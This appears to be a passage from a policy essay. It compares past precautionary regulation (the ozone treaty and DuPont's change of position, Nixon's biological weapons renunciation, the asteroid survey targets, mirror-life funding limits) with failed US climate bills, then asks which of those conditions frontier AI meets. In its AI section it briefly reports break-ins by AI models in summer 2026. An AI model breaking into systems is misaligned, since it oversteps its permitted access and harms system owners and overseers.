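The government did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, which were harder to change. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting total CFC production, but it dropped the idea after Ronald Reagan took office. Spray cans and refrigeration used the same chemicals from the same producers, and the same scientific theory applied to both. The cost of replacing CFCs is therefore a likely reason the government treated the two uses differently, though the change of president also mattered.

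DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, argued that the government should wait for more research because ozone would disappear slowly and scientists would soon have answers. The argument had some basis, since panels of the National Academy of Sciences had lowered their estimates of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. But CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so any damage would continue long after production stopped.

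In May 1985 British scientists reported an ozone hole that no model had predicted. Springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s.

### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont's change of position

In September 1987, representatives of 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut by mid-1994 and another 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. At the time, scientists were still flying instruments through the ozone hole to find its cause. They announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible two weeks after the treaty was signed. The U.S. Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 the following March.

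DuPont resisted for much of this period. *Du Pont*, a critical account by Greenpeace, says that the company suspended its research on substitutes after Reagan took office. In 1986 DuPont began to support an international limit on CFCs, but in 1987 it told Congress that no immediate crisis required the United States to act alone. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from senators to stop production. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

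*There's money in the air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) emphasizes DuPont's economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international agreement could create a market for more expensive substitutes that only a few companies could make. The threat of American regulation also mattered. An environmental group's lawsuit had forced the EPA to set a deadline for deciding on further limits, and a purely American rule would have left DuPont's foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

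Suppose a company earns $20 million a year from an old chemical that many rivals also make. It could earn $60 million a year from a patented substitute, but almost nobody will pay the higher price while the old chemical is legal. If the substitute costs $200 million to develop, a worldwide ban would raise the company's profits by $40 million a year and repay the investment in five years. Without a ban, the company would lose money on the investment.

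Profit alone does not explain the timing, because substitutes were not ready. In March 1988, company officials said replacements for the main uses of CFCs were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. DuPont also faced strong competition for the $2.7 billion-a-year market. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* reports that DuPont had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989 and began selling them in 1991.

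DuPont's interest in substitutes probably made it willing to accept a treaty, while the threat of regulation and the new evidence determined when it accepted one. Falkner (2005) argues more generally that companies help shape environmental agreements because they control the development of new technology. That gives governments a reason to create demand for a safer product before it is ready.

The treaty was also easy to tighten. Without ratifying a new agreement, governments could speed up cuts in chemicals it already covered, and in 1990 they agreed to a full phase-out of CFCs. The treaty has stopped 99% of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). A Duke University timeline shows the ozone hole reaching its largest size in 2000.

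### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stockpile. He did not need a vote in Congress. His advisers had concluded that the weapons were unreliable, that the United States could deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and that developing cheap biological weapons would encourage poorer countries to copy them. The army made the weapons itself, so there was no large industry to object.

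The previous year, thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. Although nerve gas is a chemical weapon, the deaths also drew attention to the biological weapons program.

Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its own program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. Nixon ended a dangerous American program and gave up little by doing so, since his own advisers did not think the weapons were very useful. His decision is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would give up a technology it considers essential.

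### The two asteroid targets

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90% of nearby asteroids at least one kilometer wide within ten years. An asteroid that size could kill people around the world by filling the air with dust and ruining harvests. Scientists had recently watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave marks as wide as Earth. NASA reached the target around 2010, a little late, and found no large asteroid on course to hit Earth in the next century.

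In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90% of nearby asteroids at least 140 meters wide by the end of 2020. These are much fainter, and there are about 25,000 of them, compared with about 1,000 of the larger ones. By the deadline, astronomers had found only about 40%.

In 2010 a National Research Council panel said that NASA could not meet the deadline because presidents had not requested the money and Congress had not provided it. Political opposition doesn't explain the missed target, because neither party opposed the search and it imposed no costs on industry. Passing a law was easy in both cases, but meeting the 2005 target also required hundreds of millions of dollars for something voters would rarely notice. NASA now plans to launch a space telescope for the search by June 2028.

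### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules have a left-handed or right-handed form, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can make mirror images of some of them. A mirror bacterium, built entirely from mirror-image molecules, might evade people's immune systems and the viruses that normally kill bacteria. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) says scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

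Until recently, governments funded work toward mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants totaling nearly $4 million for this purpose in 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of the dangers. The Carnegie Endowment notes that several scientists who once tried to create mirror bacteria now think nobody should.

The US government responded with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the president's deadline. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the research that federal agencies may not fund. According to another footnote, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would require a new law. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow similar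 rules, so it has the same gap as the 1976 guidelines.

The policy attracted attention for reasons other than mirror life. NIH's director discussed gain-of-function research and foreign laboratories in his announcement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026), but he did not discuss mirror life.

Other bodies have taken smaller steps. An American and a Chinese nongovernmental organization jointly said that nobody should ever create mirror organisms and called for national and international safeguards (NTI). The British government has promised to work on identifying and reducing the risks, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026).

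A ban on mirror organisms would sacrifice unusually little, because mirror bacteria have few known uses and scientists could still work on mirror proteins, which might make longer-lasting medicines. Deciding which intermediate steps to allow is harder. Some scientists would ban the mirror ribosome, a working mirror version of the structure that cells use to make proteins, while others think it would be a valuable tool. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a 2025 warning, said in BBC Science Focus's *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"* that the line should not be "just before the final bad outcome."

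The warning about mirror bacteria may be exaggerated. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work on mirror bacteria. *Mirror Life*, a skeptical essay, argues that earlier warnings about biotechnology led to calls for bans, but the predicted disasters never happened. Even if the skeptics are right, a ban on creating whole mirror bacteria would sacrifice little. Their case against broad limits on mirror molecules is stronger.

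### Comparing the cases

The table compares the five cases with the climate bills that failed in the US Senate between 2003 and 2010. The column on recombinant DNA describes the rules of 1974 to 1976.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Biological weapons | Asteroids | Mirror life | US climate bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | On caution, less on the danger | Partial in 1978, strong by 1988 | Broad, with some military dissent | Strong | Broad, with some dissent | Strong on the cause |
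| Cost to industry | Low | Moderate | Very low | None | Very low | High |
| Available substitutes | Weakened bacteria | Easy for sprays, expected for the rest | Other weapons | None needed | Mirror molecules | Partial and often expensive |
| Number of firms | Few | Five US producers, many users | Very few | None | None known | Thousands |
| Executive power to act alone | Yes, through grants | Yes in 1978, but the treaty needed the Senate | Yes | Partly, but NASA needed money | Yes, through grants | Partly |
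| Visible sign of danger | No | Not in 1978, yes by 1987 | Indirect | Yes, on Jupiter | No | Yes, but gradual |
| Partisan division | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | High by 2009 |

Neither expert agreement nor visible signs of danger explain why the Senate climate bills failed and the other efforts succeeded. Climate scientists agreed about the cause of warming long before 2009, while biologists in 1974 disagreed about whether their experiments were dangerous at all. The NIH guidelines, the spray-can ban and the mirror life policy all came without visible signs of danger, but people could already see some effects of climate change when the bills failed.

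The cases differ in cost, substitutes, the number of firms and partisan division. They differ only partly in executive power, because the EPA could also regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, although the courts later limited its authority.

Comparing these cases helps show which conditions matter. The spray-can ban suggests that substitutes matter, because the government acted first where CFCs were easiest to replace. Britain's Climate Change Act passed despite high costs and thousands of affected firms, so agreement between parties can sometimes overcome both obstacles. The genetic engineering rules suggest that executive power helps, since NIH finished its guidelines about 16 months after Asilomar while Congress never passed a bill. But scientists had also become less worried by the time Congress considered one, so executive power may not be the only reason for the difference.

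The effect of the number of firms is harder to judge. A small group is easier to negotiate with, as the ozone talks showed, but Olson's theory predicts that it will also be better at organizing against a rule.

### How much can these cases prove?

Six cases are too few to test seven conditions reliably. If a coin toss determined whether a condition favored action in each case, the chance that it would favor action in all five successes but not in the climate case would be one in 64. The chance that at least one of the seven would fit this pattern is about 10%. Four fit it in the table, which would be very unlikely if the conditions were independent. But they are closely related, because a substitute lowers the cost of a rule, which gives parties less reason to fight over it.

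Asilomar and Montreal are also famous partly because governments acted, and people forget proposals that had similar advantages but failed. Better oversight of private pathogen laboratories would cost little and affect few companies, yet Congress has not closed the gap in oversight since federal auditors first warned about the laboratories in 2007. These conditions therefore make action easier but do not ensure it. A stronger study would start with a list of early warnings, including false alarms, and then check which ones governments acted on.

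Some of the risks were also smaller than people feared, so the lack of a disaster is weak evidence that the rules worked. Genetic engineering would probably not have caused an epidemic even without the guidelines, and the asteroid search didn't prevent an impact. The evidence for the ozone treaty is much stronger, because scientists measured the damage and its cause. In a 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists, CFC production kept growing and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

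A precaution can be right even if the danger turns out to be small. The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments imposed little burden, lasted seven months and gave scientists time to think. Its supporters changed their minds when the evidence changed. The same reasoning would not justify a burdensome or permanent ban if the evidence were equally weak.

Visible signs of danger deserve more weight than the table gives them. The ozone hole preceded the Montreal Protocol, and the comet preceded the asteroid law. Neither was a catastrophe, but both probably helped persuade politicians. Without such signs, democracies adopted narrower measures that bound mainly publicly funded researchers or affected products with cheap replacements. Those cases are weak evidence that a democracy would impose costly limits because of a purely theoretical risk.

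### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

In late 2026, frontier AI clearly meets only one of the seven conditions: a handful of companies build the most capable models. It partly meets several others.

Experts agree more widely that developers should test their models and report serious incidents than they do on how likely a catastrophe is. The experts' position is closer to that of biologists in 1974 than to that of atmospheric scientists in 1988. Signs of danger are also visible, such as the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, though nobody was reported hurt.

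Partisan division is moderate, since safety bills have attracted sponsors from both parties but the president and Republican leaders have opposed acting.

The executive branch has less control over AI than NIH had over genetic engineering. Private investors pay for frontier models, so the government can't control their development by withholding grants. President Biden's reporting order relied on existing law but could not stop a model's release. A president can still act on some matters, such as diplomacy. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

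Frontier AI has no good substitute. A refrigerator works as well with another coolant, and a drug researcher can use mirror proteins without making mirror bacteria. But an AI model that can write useful software can also help attack a computer network, and companies are competing to make their models more capable. A smaller model is safer for some tasks, but it can't replace a frontier model in the work customers pay the most for. A developer has DuPont's reason to support a ban on its own main product only if it expects to sell a safer model that competitors can't easily copy.

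The cost to companies depends heavily on the rule. Incident reports and yearly audits are cheap for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, which may be one reason states have been able to require them. Limits on how capable a model may become, or how quickly, could cost the leading companies far more. These limits therefore look more like the climate bills than the successful cases, which reporting rules resemble more closely.
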